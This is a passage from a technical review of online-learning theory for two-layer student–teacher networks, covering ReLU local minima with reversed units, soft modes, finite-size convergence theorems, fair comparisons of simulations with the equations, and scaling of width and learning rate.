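|---|---|---|---|
| Error function | first | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Error function | both | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| ReLU | first | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| ReLU | both, small start | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear | first | 0.50 | 1.25 |
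| Linear | both, small start | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Extra units can also reduce the error when the second layer is not trained. Goldt and colleagues showed this with linear students, fixing their output weights at $1/K$ and the teacher's at $1/M$. The error fell as $K$ grew, and was lower than when both layers were trained from small initial weights. This better solution is also a fixed point of two-layer training, but students that started with small random weights never reached it. The conservation law prevents them from reaching it, because the solution's output weights are much smaller than its first-layer vectors.

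### How ReLU students share a teacher unit

Straat and Biehl compared ReLU and error-function students with $K=3$, $M=2$, fixed output weights and no label noise. In both, the first student unit learned the first teacher unit. In the error-function student, the third unit then learned the second teacher unit, and the second unit's weight vector shrank to zero. The ReLU student used both remaining units to learn the second teacher unit. Their weight vectors ended with squared lengths of 0.24 and 0.27 and an overlap of 0.25, so each was about half of the second teacher vector.

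Two ReLU student units can share the work of one teacher unit because $\max(0,ax)=a\max(0,x)$ for any positive $a$. Units with vectors $aw^*$ and $(1-a)w^*$ add up to the teacher unit for every $a$ between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many perfect students. Splitting a vector this way does not preserve the output of an error-function unit, because the error function is curved. An error-function student with fixed output weights must therefore set the vector of a single spare unit to zero. With two spare units, it could also give them opposite vectors, whose outputs cancel.

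Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that if the teacher vectors of a ReLU network are perpendicular and have length one, every student vector at zero loss is a non-negative multiple of a single teacher vector, and the coefficients for each teacher vector add up to 1. A coefficient can be zero, which is consistent with the observation by Huang and colleagues that surplus units shrink to zero. The zero-loss solutions differ only in how the student vectors divide each teacher vector among themselves, so the division in a particular run depends on how training reaches this set of solutions.

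This freedom changes the shape of the loss around the solutions. For $K=M$, Safran and colleagues prove that the loss is strongly convex near every perfect student, which means that it curves upwards in all directions. For $K>M$ it is not even convex, because there are points arbitrarily close to any perfect student whose vectors are all nonzero where the loss curves downwards in some direction. The gradient still points reliably away from the solution in most directions, in a sense that they make precise, but the usual proofs of fast convergence no longer apply.

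### Flat directions and slow convergence

Error-function students can also converge slowly when several units copy the same teacher unit. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021) multiplies the student's output by $\sqrt M/K$ and the teacher's by $1/\sqrt M$. The output weights stay fixed, but reproducing one teacher unit takes $K/M$ student units, so no student unit is spare.

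For $M=2$ and $K=4$, Richert and colleagues linearised the equations around the perfect student, keeping the symmetry between the two groups of units. Two of the four eigenvalues are negative, about $-0.011\eta$ and $-0.11\eta$. The other two are zero and correspond to changes in which the two copies of a teacher unit move in opposite directions, leaving the output unchanged to first order. The researchers call these slow directions soft modes.

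If $\delta$ is the size of such a change, the output error is of order $\delta^2$ and the loss of order $\delta^4$. The gradient that drives $\delta$ back to zero is then proportional to $\delta^3$, so $\delta$ falls as $1/\sqrt\alpha$ and the loss as $1/\alpha^2$. With $K=M$ the loss falls exponentially. Numerical solutions confirmed both decay rates.

Slow convergence matters less when the labels are noisy, because the noise keeps the error above a floor. In Richert and colleagues' solutions for $M=2$ and $K=2$, 4 and 6, this floor was roughly proportional to $1/K$. This agrees with the general noise formula, which gives $\eta\sigma^2M/(2\sqrt3\,\pi K)$ when $v_i^2=M/K^2$. The error can therefore fall as hidden units are added even if the second layer isn't trained, provided its fixed weights are small enough.

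Quadratic students have even more freedom, because rotating the student vectors among themselves leaves the output unchanged. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* gives the dimension of the set of perfect students as $KM-M(M+1)/2$, which is 12 for $K=6$ and $M=3$. The set is continuous even for $K=M$, as long as there are at least two units.

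Training ends at the perfect student closest to the starting point. If the student vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the matrix

$$\bar S=R\,(R^\top R)^{-1/2}$$

does not change during training, and the final overlaps are $R=\sqrt{K/M}\,\bar S$ when each network divides its output by its number of units. Take $M=1$ and two student units with initial overlaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Their final overlaps are 0.85 and 1.13, in the same ratio. The tiny random overlaps at the start therefore determine how the units divide the work.

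Extra quadratic units hardly shorten the initial plateau. If the learning rate is proportional to $K$, which is close to the best choice in the numerical solutions, the time constant for escaping it depends only on $M$. Extra units also add $(N-M)(K-M)$ flat directions around each perfect student, or 2,343 for $K=6$, $M=3$ and $N=784$. Moving along one of them changes the output only at second order, as in Richert and colleagues' soft modes, so the last part of the error should fall as $1/\alpha^2$ here too.

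### ReLU students that point the wrong way

All the final states so far have zero error if the labels are clean, but ReLU students often end in states with nonzero error. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved with the help of a computer that the loss has local minima where it is above zero, for orthonormal teacher vectors and $K=M$ from 6 to 20.

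They ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished at a point with clearly positive loss. They then checked, with arithmetic that excludes rounding errors, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and they bounded how fast this curvature can change nearby. Together these facts imply that a true local minimum lies within $2\times10^{-6}$ of the point in all cases. The minima also exist in higher input dimensions. If the dimension is high enough, they exist for almost all random teachers, because random vectors are then nearly perpendicular.

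To see what these minima look like, Huang and colleagues integrated the gradient-flow equations from 10,000 random starts with $K=M=17$. They found that the final losses cluster at discrete levels, each corresponding to a number $k_1$ of student units that point against a teacher vector instead of along it. The student is perfect at $k_1=0$, and the loss rises with $k_1$.

A reversed unit can persist because the other units supply the linear part it lacks, as in the second low-error state that Oostwal and colleagues found. If the unit had the vector $-w^*_n$ and nothing else changed, the missing $\rho_n$ would give a loss of $\tfrac12$. But each of the $K-1$ correctly aligned units can add a small multiple $c\,w^*_n$ to its vector, which contributes about $c\rho_n$ whenever that unit is active. Half of them are active on a typical input, so $c\approx2/K$ restores the missing term on average.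 The remaining error comes from variation in the number of active units. The best $c$ gives a loss of about $1/(2K)$, or 0.03 for $K=17$, and further small adjustments lower it.

After this compensation, turning the reversed unit around would make the output too large unless all the other units changed back at the same time. Huang and colleagues find that the configuration is stable as long as few units are reversed. More reversed units require more compensation, and eventually the configuration becomes unstable. Larger networks get stuck more often, as one would expect because the error from a reversed unit shrinks as $1/K$. The share of runs that ended in a local minimum was 0.9% for $K=M=6$, 33% for 10 and 95% for 20.

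Huang and colleagues saw no reversed units in a few runs with 12-unit error-function networks. Reversing a ReLU unit preserves the even part of its output, $|\rho_n|/2$, which carries the information specific to that unit. The error function has no even part, so reversing a unit changes the sign of its entire contribution.

They also trained students under constraints. With the length of every vector fixed at $Q_{ii}=1$, 14% of runs with $K=M=17$ reached the global minimum, compared with 13% without the constraint, and the families of minima were similar. Compensation therefore works mainly by tilting the aligned vectors, although Huang and colleagues also emphasise changes in length. When they forced the student vectors to stay perpendicular to one another, which prevents the necessary tilts, the discrete levels disappeared, but training failed altogether, with final losses between 0.18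 and 0.30. Fixing the lengths harms training when the student has spare units. With $K=19$ and $M=17$, the lowest loss was 0.355, because the two extra units can neither shrink nor share a teacher vector.

### Calculating the loss levels

To calculate the levels, Huang and colleagues use symmetry in the same way as Goldt and colleagues. They divide the student into $k_1$ reversed units and $k_2$ aligned ones and assume that all units in a group are equivalent. For $k_1=2$ and $k_2=3$ the overlaps with the teacher are

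$$R=\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c&c&c\\b&a&c&c&c\\d&d&f&h&h\\d&d&h&f&h\\d&d&h&h&f\end{pmatrix}.$$

$R$ contains six unknowns, and $Q$, which has the same block structure, contains five more. Setting the rates of change to zero gives 11 equations for any $k_1$ and $k_2$, instead of 442 distinct ones for $K=M=17$. Huang and colleagues solve them with Newton's method, and the resulting losses agree with the peaks in the distribution of simulated final losses. The peaks broaden at finite input dimension.

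Two findings support the block structure. In the simulated minima, the squared lengths of the student vectors fall into two clusters whose relative sizes match $k_1$ and $k_2$. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, had already found that the local minima reached by stochastic gradient descent keep most of the symmetry of the perfect solution. A student with $k_1$ reversed units fits this description, since swapping two units of the same group along with their teacher units leaves it unchanged.

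Since the calculation assumes gradient flow, it applies to online learning only in the limit of small learning rates.

### How extra units remove local minima

Adding one or two student units makes a perfect result much more likely. Huang and colleagues classified the final states of 10,000 runs for each network size with $M=17$:

| Reversed units $k_1$ | $K=17$ | $K=18$ | $K=19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
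| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

The columns for $K=17$ and $K=18$ do not add up to 100% because some students had more than four reversed units or had not settled.

Safran and colleagues had already proved part of this effect. When a student with $K=M$ is at a local minimum, splitting one of its units into two that point in the same direction and add up to the original vector leaves the output unchanged. Under a condition on the lengths of the vectors, however, the new student is at a saddle point, from which the loss can decrease as the two units move apart. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, students at such minima returned to them after a small random disturbance of the weights when $K=M$, but escaped once they had an extra unit.

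The theorem applies only to minima carried over from a smaller student to a larger one. Huang and colleagues found that the larger student also has local minima of its own. With one extra unit, the family with $k_1=1$ disappears, but families with two or more reversed units survive in a modified form, with a nonzero vector for the extra unit. Splitting a unit of a smaller student does not produce these states, so finding them requires solving the fixed-point equations again for the larger student.

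One extra hidden unit also helps less as the networks grow. For $M=8$ it reduced the share of runs that ended in local minima from 13% to 0.07%, but for $M=19$ only from 93% to 51%.

Safran and Shamir's experiments show the same trend. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes up to 20 units. Local minima were common for $K=M$ and much rarer for $K=M+1$, although the computer-assisted proof confirms that several pairs with $K=M+1$ have them. They found no local minima with two or more extra units.

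The figures for $K=19$ are less certain than they appear in the table, because a second table in Huang and colleagues' paper, which compares training methods, contradicts the first. In the second table, also based on 10,000 runs per size, only 77.50% of students with $K=19$ reach the global minimum under plain gradient descent, compared with 99.63% in the first. The appendix cannot be used to settle the difference because its statistics stop at one extra unit. For $K=18$ the paper gives three different values: 57.50% in the appendix, 59.29% in the first table and 64.18% in the second. Sampling error is about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the gap between the lowest and highest values.

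The higher figure for $K=19$ is more plausible. If more than a fifth of these students got stuck, Safran and Shamir should have seen over 200 local minima in their 1,000 runs with the same numbers of units. When Huang and colleagues trained both layers, 99.48% of students reached the global minimum. The lower figure is probably due to some runs not having finished. Students with spare units approach zero loss slowly, so their classification depends on the stopping time and the loss threshold. Huang and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

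Even the higher figure leaves 0.36% of students in local minima. That would be three or four in 1,000 runs, and Safran and Shamir found none in that many. A difference this small could be due to chance or different random starts. Two extra units therefore make local minima rare at this size, but the minima with two and three reversed units in Huang and colleagues' table suggest that some still exist.

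## How closely finite networks follow the equations

For online learning, the equations of motion are exact only in the limit of infinite input dimension. The overlaps of a finite network scatter around the solution because the random parts of the individual steps do not cancel completely. The size of the deviation depends on the training time and the learning rate, but most of all on whether the network has to leave a plateau.

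### The convergence theorem

Goldt and colleagues proved a bound on the deviation. Let $m^\mu$ be the list of all overlaps and output weights after $\mu$ examples, and $m(\alpha)$ the solution of the equations from the same start. For any fixed training time $T$,

$$\max_{0\le\mu\le NT}\big\langle\|m^\mu-m(\mu/N)\|\big\rangle\le\frac{C(T)}{\sqrt N},$$

where $C(T)$ does not depend on $N$. Four times as many inputs halve the bound. It applies to the average deviation at each moment, so it does not limit the largest deviation within a run.

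The proof first shows that the average change in the overlaps per step, given their current values, equals the right-hand side of the equations divided by $N$, with an error of at most order $N^{-3/2}$. Over $NT$ steps, these errors add up to at most order $1/\sqrt N$. The proof then shows that the random part of each change has variance of order $1/N^2$.

The theorem follows from these two facts by a coupling argument. An artificial sequence that receives the same random changes as the network, but takes its average changes from the equations, stays close to the network. A second artificial sequence follows the equations in steps of $1/N$ without randomness, so it differs from the exact solution by only about $1/N$. The two sequences differ because random changes accumulate in the first. A gap between them can cause further growth in the gap, because the rates of change depend on the overlaps,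 but for bounded activations it grows at most exponentially.

The supplement bounds the gap between the two artificial sequences by $C(T)/N$. This bound is too small, because $NT$ independent random changes of order $1/N$ add up to about $\sqrt{T/N}$. The theorem still holds because its own bound is of that size.

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a fixed start, and an activation function that is bounded along with its first two derivatives, which excludes ReLU, linear and polynomial activations. Goldt and colleagues also leave open how $C(T)$ depends on $T$. Their proof allows deviations from the equations to grow exponentially with time, and on a plateau they do. A deviation of order $1/\sqrt N$ in an unstable direction reaches order 1 at about the time a randomly initialised student leaves the plateau, because the deviation and the student's own displacement from the plateau start at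 the same size and grow at the same rate.

The theorem is therefore most informative for students whose starting overlaps differ by a fixed amount, say 0.01, at every $N$. Such a student leaves the plateau at a fixed time, and the deviation at that time shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. With random starting weights, the student leaves the plateau later as $N$ grows, so for any fixed $T$ the theorem describes only the plateau once $N$ is large enough.

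### Results for unbounded activations

An older theorem covers many of the excluded cases. Reents and Urbanczik (1998), in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, considered any online rule whose order parameters are products of two state vectors. They require the equations to have smoothly varying rates near the solution, and the average changes and the starting values to converge as $N$ grows. They also limit the size of the changes: $N$ times the change in the overlaps must have a root mean square of at most $C(|Q|+1)$, where $|Q|$ is the size of the whole list of overlaps. The mean squared deviation from the solution is then at most

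$$4\Big(\frac1N+l^2+h^2\Big)e^{4A\alpha},$$

where $l$ is the error in the starting overlaps, $h$ the error in the average changes, and $A$ a constant. Here the exponential growth with time is explicit.

A ReLU soft committee machine meets the growth condition, because its output error grows only in proportion to the lengths of the weight vectors. Its rates also vary smoothly enough as long as every student vector has a positive length and no two lie on one line. If two do, the squared term can fail to vary smoothly enough, because the fraction of inputs that activate both units has an infinite slope at that point as a function of the units' correlation. The 1998 theorem thus applies to many ReLU runs that the 2019 theorem excludes, and Straat and Biehl rely on it for their ReLU equations.

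If the output weights learn too, the squared term can grow as their fourth power, which violates the growth condition. Reents and Urbanczik show that the overlaps still converge in probability, so the chance of a deviation above any fixed size goes to zero. However, the average over all runs may differ from the deterministic solution. Their example is a random walk whose steps are proportional to $Q-1$, where $Q$ is the squared length of the walking vector. The deterministic solution approaches $Q=1$ from below and never crosses it, but in rare runs the walk does cross it, takes ever larger steps and diverges. A few such runs can dominate the average.

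*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) requires conditions only on bounded regions of the order parameters. Its theorem allows unbounded activations, such as polynomials, and many tasks besides copying a teacher. It proves that the whole path of the order parameters converges but gives no rate in $N$, so an experimenter cannot use it to determine whether 784 inputs are enough.

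Near a stationary point, the theorem can describe fluctuations when applied to overlaps multiplied by $\sqrt N$. The random changes in these rescaled overlaps do not cancel, so the limit is a stochastic differential equation. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, derives this limit for one student unit and one teacher unit whose activation has no linear term in its Hermite expansion. From a random start, the student–teacher overlap $R$ stays at zero under the deterministic equations. The rescaled overlap $\sqrt N R$ follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a force proportional to the distance from zero. The force may push the overlap away from zero, so that learning begins, or pull it back.

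For $g(x)=x^2$, the overlap $R$ can either grow from near zero or stay there. The equations for quadratic students give $dR/d\alpha=6\eta(1-Q)R$ near $R=0$, so the overlap grows if the student vector's length settles at $Q<1$. With clean labels, this happens at every learning rate for which the length settles. With a noise variance above 4, twice the variance of the teacher's output, $Q$ can settle above 1 at learning rates just below the stability limit. For $\sigma^2=10$, this happens between $\eta=0.091$ and $0.095$. The overlap then fluctuates around zero with a size of order $1/\sqrt N$, and training on any number of examples proportional to $N$ does not make it grow beyond that.

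All these results require every order parameter to change slowly. *Non-deterministic learning dynamics in large neural networks due to structural data bias* (Rae, Heimel and Coolen, 2000) describes single-layer networks in which one does not. If all input components share a nonzero mean, a single update can shift the mean pre-activation by an amount of order 1, because the small changes to all $N$ weights add up. Learning in these networks therefore stays random even as $N$ goes to infinity.

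### The size of the deviations

A single linear unit shows how large the scatter is when there is no plateau. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the student and teacher vectors divided by $N$, which is twice the loss. With clean labels, one step multiplies $D$ by about

$$1-\frac{\eta(2-\eta)}{N}\,z^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal number that depends on the example. The logarithm of the loss is therefore a sum of independent terms. Its mean falls at the rate $\eta(2-\eta)$, as the equations predict, and its standard deviation is

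$$\eta(2-\eta)\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{N}} .$$

When the loss has fallen by a factor of 1,000, runs with $N=784$ inputs scatter by about 6% at $\eta=0.1$ and by 13% at $\eta=1$. The scatter is greater at $\eta=1$ because larger steps reach the same loss with fewer examples, so fewer random changes cancel one another. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.1$, the scatter is 1.6%.

The scatter grows relative to the loss but shrinks in absolute terms, because the random changes are proportional to the remaining error. With label noise, the absolute scatter eventually stops shrinking. In the final state the squared distance is a sum of $N$ fluctuating squares, so a single measurement of the error varies by about $\sqrt{2/N}$, or 5% for $N=784$. Averaging measurements taken at well-separated times reduces this variation.

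Besides the scatter, there is a systematic error of order $1/N$. For the linear unit, it comes from the factor $1+2/N$ in the squared term, which slows the decay slightly. At $N=784$ and $\eta=0.1$, it raises the loss by 0.09% over the same thousandfold fall. Averaging about 4,000 runs would make the statistical error that small. At $\eta=1$, the systematic error is 1.8%, and 60 runs are enough to bring the statistical error down to that size. In nonlinear networks, scatter in the overlaps adds another correction of order $1/N$, because their average rate of change differs from the rate at their average values.

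Such corrections also exist for other kinds of learning. In *Learning in large linear perceptrons*, Sollich calculated them for single-layer linear networks to find out how far results for infinite $N$ apply to networks of realistic size.

### The published comparisons

The table lists comparisons between the equations and simulations. A dash marks a value not stated with the comparison.

| Work | Activation | $K$, $M$ | $N$ | $\eta$ | Runs | Compared |
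|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldt and colleagues | error function | several, 4 | 784 | 0.2 | 1 per curve | generalisation error over time |
| Goldt and colleagues | error function, linear | several | 784 | 0.05 | 1 per point | final error with noisy labels |
| ICLR Blogposts | error function | several, 4 | 784 | – | – | loss over time; alignment of $Q$, $R$ and $v$ |
| Straat and Biehl | ReLU | 1, 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 and others | – | $R$, $Q$ and error over time |
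| Straat and Biehl | ReLU | 2, 2 | 10,000 | 0.1 | – | overlaps and error, without the squared term |
| *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* | ReLU | 2, 2 | 500 | 0.05 | 10, averaged | error, without the squared term |
| Citton and colleagues (2025) | ReLU | 2, 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 10, averaged | learning curve, with the squared term |
| Huang and colleagues | ReLU | – | – | – | – | training loss and entries of $R$ and $Q$ |
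| Huang and colleagues | ReLU | – | 196, 392, 784 | gradient flow | no trained networks | final losses |

Most of this evidence consists of simulation symbols drawn over theoretical curves. Goldt and colleagues call the agreement of their learning curves very good, and Straat and Biehl report good correspondence, but neither paper quantifies the difference between theory and simulation. A 6% error can be hard to see on a logarithmic axis, because it shifts a point by only 0.025 of a decade, less than the size of most plotting symbols. The overlays rule out large errors in the equations, such as a wrong sign or a missing term of order 1, but they cannot confirm the $1/\sqrt N$ law, because none of them measures how the deviation for the same network shrinks as the input dimension grows.

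ICLR Blogposts comes closest to reporting a measured error. It plots the alignment, which is the dot product between the trained network's overlaps and those from the equations. The alignment stays close to 1 throughout training, with small dips where the loss falls most steeply. But alignment is not a sensitive measure of error. If the two lists of overlaps have unit length, they differ by 14% at an alignment of 0.99.

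In Straat and Biehl's test with two hidden units, the equations omit the squared term but the simulated network has a learning rate of 0.1, so any disagreement could come from finite $N$ or from the missing term. Their test with one unit keeps the term and covers several learning rates, so it is a better check of the full ReLU equations. Citton and colleagues later tested the full equations with two units at $\eta=1$, where the squared term is large.

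Some results that look like tests of the equations involve no trained networks. For students with both layers trained, Goldt and colleagues plot final errors as crosses on a theoretical curve. They computed the crosses by integrating the equations of motion until they converged, so the agreement confirms the approximate formula for the final error but doesn't test the equations themselves.

The finite-size histograms of Huang and colleagues are similar. The group drew starting weights for networks with 196, 392 and 784 inputs, computed the overlaps, and integrated the gradient-flow equations from there. For Gaussian inputs these equations are exact at any $N$, so the histograms correctly show where gradient flow on the population loss would end. They contain no sampling noise because the calculation uses no examples. The teacher changes with $N$ because its vectors are random, with overlaps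 of order $1/\sqrt N$ between them and squared lengths that vary by $\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 10% for 196 inputs and 5% for 784.

These variations broaden the peaks in the distribution of final losses. The loss due to one reversed unit is roughly proportional to the squared length of the corresponding teacher vector, so the variation in length alone should give a peak a relative width of 5% to 10%. The peaks stay centred near the predicted levels and narrow as $N$ grows. Huang and colleagues also sampled ten final states with one reversed unit at each size, and the block structure of $R$ remained visible even with 196 inputs. This supports using perpendicular teacher vectors in the theory. Their direct comparison with network simulations covers the path of the loss and the overlaps, but does not test whether online learning with noisy steps produces the same histogram.

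### The moment of escape

The largest mismatches between theory and simulation usually occur at the end of a plateau. The earlier estimate of the plateau length, $\tau\ln(R\sqrt N)$ with $\tau$ the time constant of the escape, applies to an initial difference between overlaps of exactly $1/\sqrt N$. With random starting weights the difference is $s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ varies from run to run, and this changes the length by $-\tau\ln|s|$. Halving the initial difference delays the escape by $\tau\ln2$ for any $N$, so the scatter in the escape time does not shrink as the network grows.

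The size of the scatter in escape time follows from the distribution of $\ln|s|$. For two error-function units there is one unstable direction, $s$ is a single normally distributed number, and the standard deviation of the escape time is $1.1\tau$. At $\eta=0.1$ this is about 170 units of training time, compared with a typical plateau length of 390 for 1,000 inputs and 910 for a million. Networks with $K>2$ units have $(K-1)^2$ unstable directions. These are unlikely to all start with small differences, so the standard deviation falls to $0.40\tau$ for three units and $0.25\tau$ for four.

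For the network with $K=M=4$ and $\eta=0.2$ that Goldt and colleagues simulated, the small-learning-rate formula gives $\tau\approx140$, so the scatter is about 35. If the equations and the network had started from different random draws, their curves would typically have dropped at visibly different times. A match with a single run is therefore good evidence for the equations only if both start from the same overlaps.

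ICLR Blogposts reports experiments in which students trained from different random initial weights had different learning curves. When the solver was given each student's initial weights, the equations reproduced that student's curve. The seemingly random differences between runs are therefore largely differences between solutions of the same deterministic equations with different initial conditions.

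Starting from the measured overlaps works because, as the derivation showed, they are the only feature of the initial first-layer weights that affects how the overlaps evolve. An idealised start discards the information that sets the escape time. If $R=0$ at the start, for example, and the teacher vectors are mutually perpendicular and equal in length, each error-function unit keeps equal overlaps with all of them, and the equations predict a plateau that never ends.

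Finite networks still deviate somewhat from the equations because the random choice of training examples adds differences between runs. After a time $t=\eta\alpha$ these differences are of order $\sqrt{\eta t/N}$, while differences in the initial weights are of order $1/\sqrt N$. The plateau amplifies both equally. At small learning rates, differences in the initial weights dominate, and the equations can predict most of the variation in escape times. At larger learning rates, the examples seen early in training also matter, and two runs from identical weights may escape at noticeably different times.

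Very small prescribed differences cause the same problem. Straat and Biehl start two ReLU units with $R_{11}=R_{22}=10^{-3}$ and the other student–teacher overlaps at zero. With 10,000 inputs and the squared lengths they chose, random weights would have overlaps of about 0.005, so the experimenter must construct the starting weights deliberately. Even then, training at $\eta=0.1$ adds random differences of roughly 0.003 by $\alpha=10$. The escape time should therefore vary between runs by an amount comparable to the time constant, which is about 42 here.

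A shift in time also explains the dips in alignment that ICLR Blogposts found. If a network is ahead of the equations by a small time $\delta$, their losses differ by $\delta$ times the slope of the loss curve. The difference is negligible on the plateau, peaks during the drop, and disappears as both approach the same final state.

### Averages over several runs

Averaging the loss over runs reduces ordinary scatter but smooths out sharp drops. If ten student networks leave the plateau at different times, their average loss falls gradually, even though each network's loss drops steeply. A single solution of the equations also has a steep drop, so it will disagree with the average even if the equations would match each run when solved from that run's starting overlaps.

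The distortion persists after most students have escaped, because the few still on the plateau contribute most of the average loss. For two error-function units, the share of students still on the plateau eventually falls as $e^{-\alpha/\tau}$, since it equals the probability that the initial difference was small enough to delay escape that long. At $\eta=0.1$, the average loss then shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 152 units of training time, while the loss of each specialised student shrinks by the same factor every 113. Fitting the final decay to the average curve would therefore underestimate how fast a specialised student's loss falls.

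The comparison in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* uses an average over runs. The plateau has the same height in every run, so averaging gives a more precise estimate of it. For the plateau's length, it is better to measure each run's escape time or to align the curves at their drops before averaging.

One can also solve the equations once for each network, starting from that network's initial overlaps, and compare the average of these solutions with the average over the networks. Both averages then include the same spread of escape times, except for the spread due to the examples.

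### Runs that end in different states

A small deviation from the equations can change a network's final state near a boundary between two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to different final states. A solution of the equations that starts close to such a boundary always ends in the same minimum, but a finite network with the same initial overlaps may cross the boundary and end in another, in which case shifting one curve in time cannot make it match the other.

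This matters in practice for ReLU students with $K=M=17$, where Huang and colleagues found many families of local minima. All student–teacher overlaps start near zero, so small differences between them help determine how many units end up reversed. Random changes during training can offset these differences, as they can on a plateau. At low learning rates the equations should predict the final state of most runs, but no one has published a count of how often they do.

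In some tasks the final state remains random even for infinitely long inputs. Ben Arous and colleagues trained two-layer networks to classify points drawn from Gaussian clusters. With two clusters and random starting weights, the network first approaches a poor classifier with probability $\tfrac12$. With clusters arranged so that no linear boundary separates the classes, the probability of a poor classifier is $\tfrac{29}{32}$. The outcome is random because the signs and relative sizes of the initial weights stay random as $N$ grows. Once these are set, the path follows a deterministic equation. The probability of approaching the best possible classifier tends to 1 as the hidden layer gets wider.

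In such cases, the useful comparison is between distributions of final states. With 1,000 trained networks and 1,000 solutions of the equations, a share of 13% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point in each set, so a difference of 5 points would be clear evidence against the equations or the solver. Both sets need the same rule for deciding when a run has finished, because slow runs would otherwise be counted as local minima.

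The numbering of the units is arbitrary, so Huang and colleagues reorder the student units before comparing final matrices. If the equations start from the network's own overlaps, they keep its numbering and no reordering is needed.

### Running a fair comparison

A fair test begins by computing $Q$, $R$ and $T$ from the weights of the actual networks, including the teacher's overlaps $T$, which are easy to forget. If the teacher's vectors are random, their squared lengths differ from the assumed $T_{nn}=1$ by about 5% at $N=784$. Mixing measured and assumed overlaps can even produce a negative loss. For a linear unit with a perfect student and a teacher of squared length 1.05, the loss formula gives $-0.025$ with the measured $Q=R=1.05$ and the assumed $T=1$. One can either use the measured $T$ or make the teacher vectors exactly perpendicular and equally long before training.

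The equations must also match the network's training procedure. If each update averages the gradient over $B$ new examples, the solver should advance time by $1/N$ per update and divide the squared term by $B$. ICLR Blogposts derives its equations for batches but drops the factor $1/B$ when taking the limit, so the printed squared term is correct only for $B=1$. It also includes the constant $\sigma^2/2$ in the generalisation error, whereas Goldt and colleagues leave it out. With noisy labels, this constant can be much larger than the rest of the error late in training.

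The network's error should be computed from its measured overlaps, as in the example with one ReLU unit. Estimating it on a test set of 1,000 examples would add a sampling error of about 4%, which is as large as the effect under study. The loss formula is still worth checking once against a large test set, because a mistake in a Gaussian average would affect both the theory and the measurement, so comparing the two might not reveal it.

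To separate the randomness of the examples from that of the starting weights, one can train several networks from identical weights on different examples, then repeat this from other starting weights. The spread within each group comes from the examples and should shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ at a fixed time, as long as no plateau amplifies it. One can test this by training networks with $N = 250$, 1,000 and 4,000 inputs from the same starting overlaps and checking whether the spread halves each time. The variation between groups should match the variation between the corresponding solutions of the equations.

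Restarting the solver at regular intervals, say every 10 units of training time, avoids the amplification. At each restart, one resets the equations to the network's current overlaps, then records the difference between the two just before the next restart. Each interval tests the rates of change at one stage of training, such as the escape or the steep drop, without carrying over earlier deviations. If the differences average to zero over many runs, the equations are right. A consistent difference in one direction points to a missing term, a solver error or a correction of order $1/N$, and repeating the test at a larger $N$ shows whether the $1/N$ correction is the cause.

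## Hidden layers that grow with the input dimension

With $K=M=100$, the student has 15,050 distinct changing overlaps, and each evaluation of the squared term requires 400 million values of $I_4$. When both hidden layers are as wide as the input ($K=M=N$), there are about $\tfrac32N^2$ overlaps but only $N^2$ student weights, so tracking overlaps instead of weights makes the problem larger. Wide networks need a coarser description, and the right one depends on how the learning rate and the two hidden layers grow with $N$.

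### Scaling the learning rate and the width together

*Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) divides each network's output by its number of hidden units, which sets $v_i=1/K$ in the equations of motion. One example then changes the overlaps by an amount of order $\eta/(KN)$ through the linear terms and $\eta^2/(K^2N)$ through the squared term. The second amount is $\eta/K$ times the first, so the behaviour for large $N$ depends on whether $\eta/K$ shrinks, stays constant or grows. If $K$ grows as $N^\kappa$ and $\eta$ as $N^{-\delta}$, then $\eta/K$ varies as $N^{-s}$ with $s=\kappa+\delta$.

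| $\eta/K$ as $N$ grows | Terms that remain | Result | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| shrinks ($s>0$) | linear | final error goes to zero, even with noisy labels | $N^{1+s}$ |
| constant ($s=0$) | linear and squared | label noise leaves a final error | $N$ |
| grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$ ($-\tfrac12<s<0$) | squared | student learns nothing | $N^{1+2s}$ |
| grows faster than $\sqrt N$ ($s<-\tfrac12$) | no equations guaranteed | unknown | – |

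The classical theory, with $K$ and $\eta$ fixed, belongs to the second row. Widening the hidden layer at the same learning rate moves the network into the first row, where the squared term vanishes, but the student then needs more examples. When $K$ is proportional to $N$ and $\eta$ is fixed, it needs on the order of $N^2$ examples, about as many as it has weights.

In the third row, the student–teacher overlaps keep their starting values while the student vectors perform a random walk, as one would expect above the largest stable learning rate. For large error-function networks with unit output weights, that limit was $\sqrt3\,\pi/K$. With $v_i=1/K$ it becomes $\sqrt3\,\pi K$, so any learning rate that grows faster than $K$ eventually exceeds it. In the last row, a single example can change the squared lengths by a finite amount, and there are no longer many small steps to average over.

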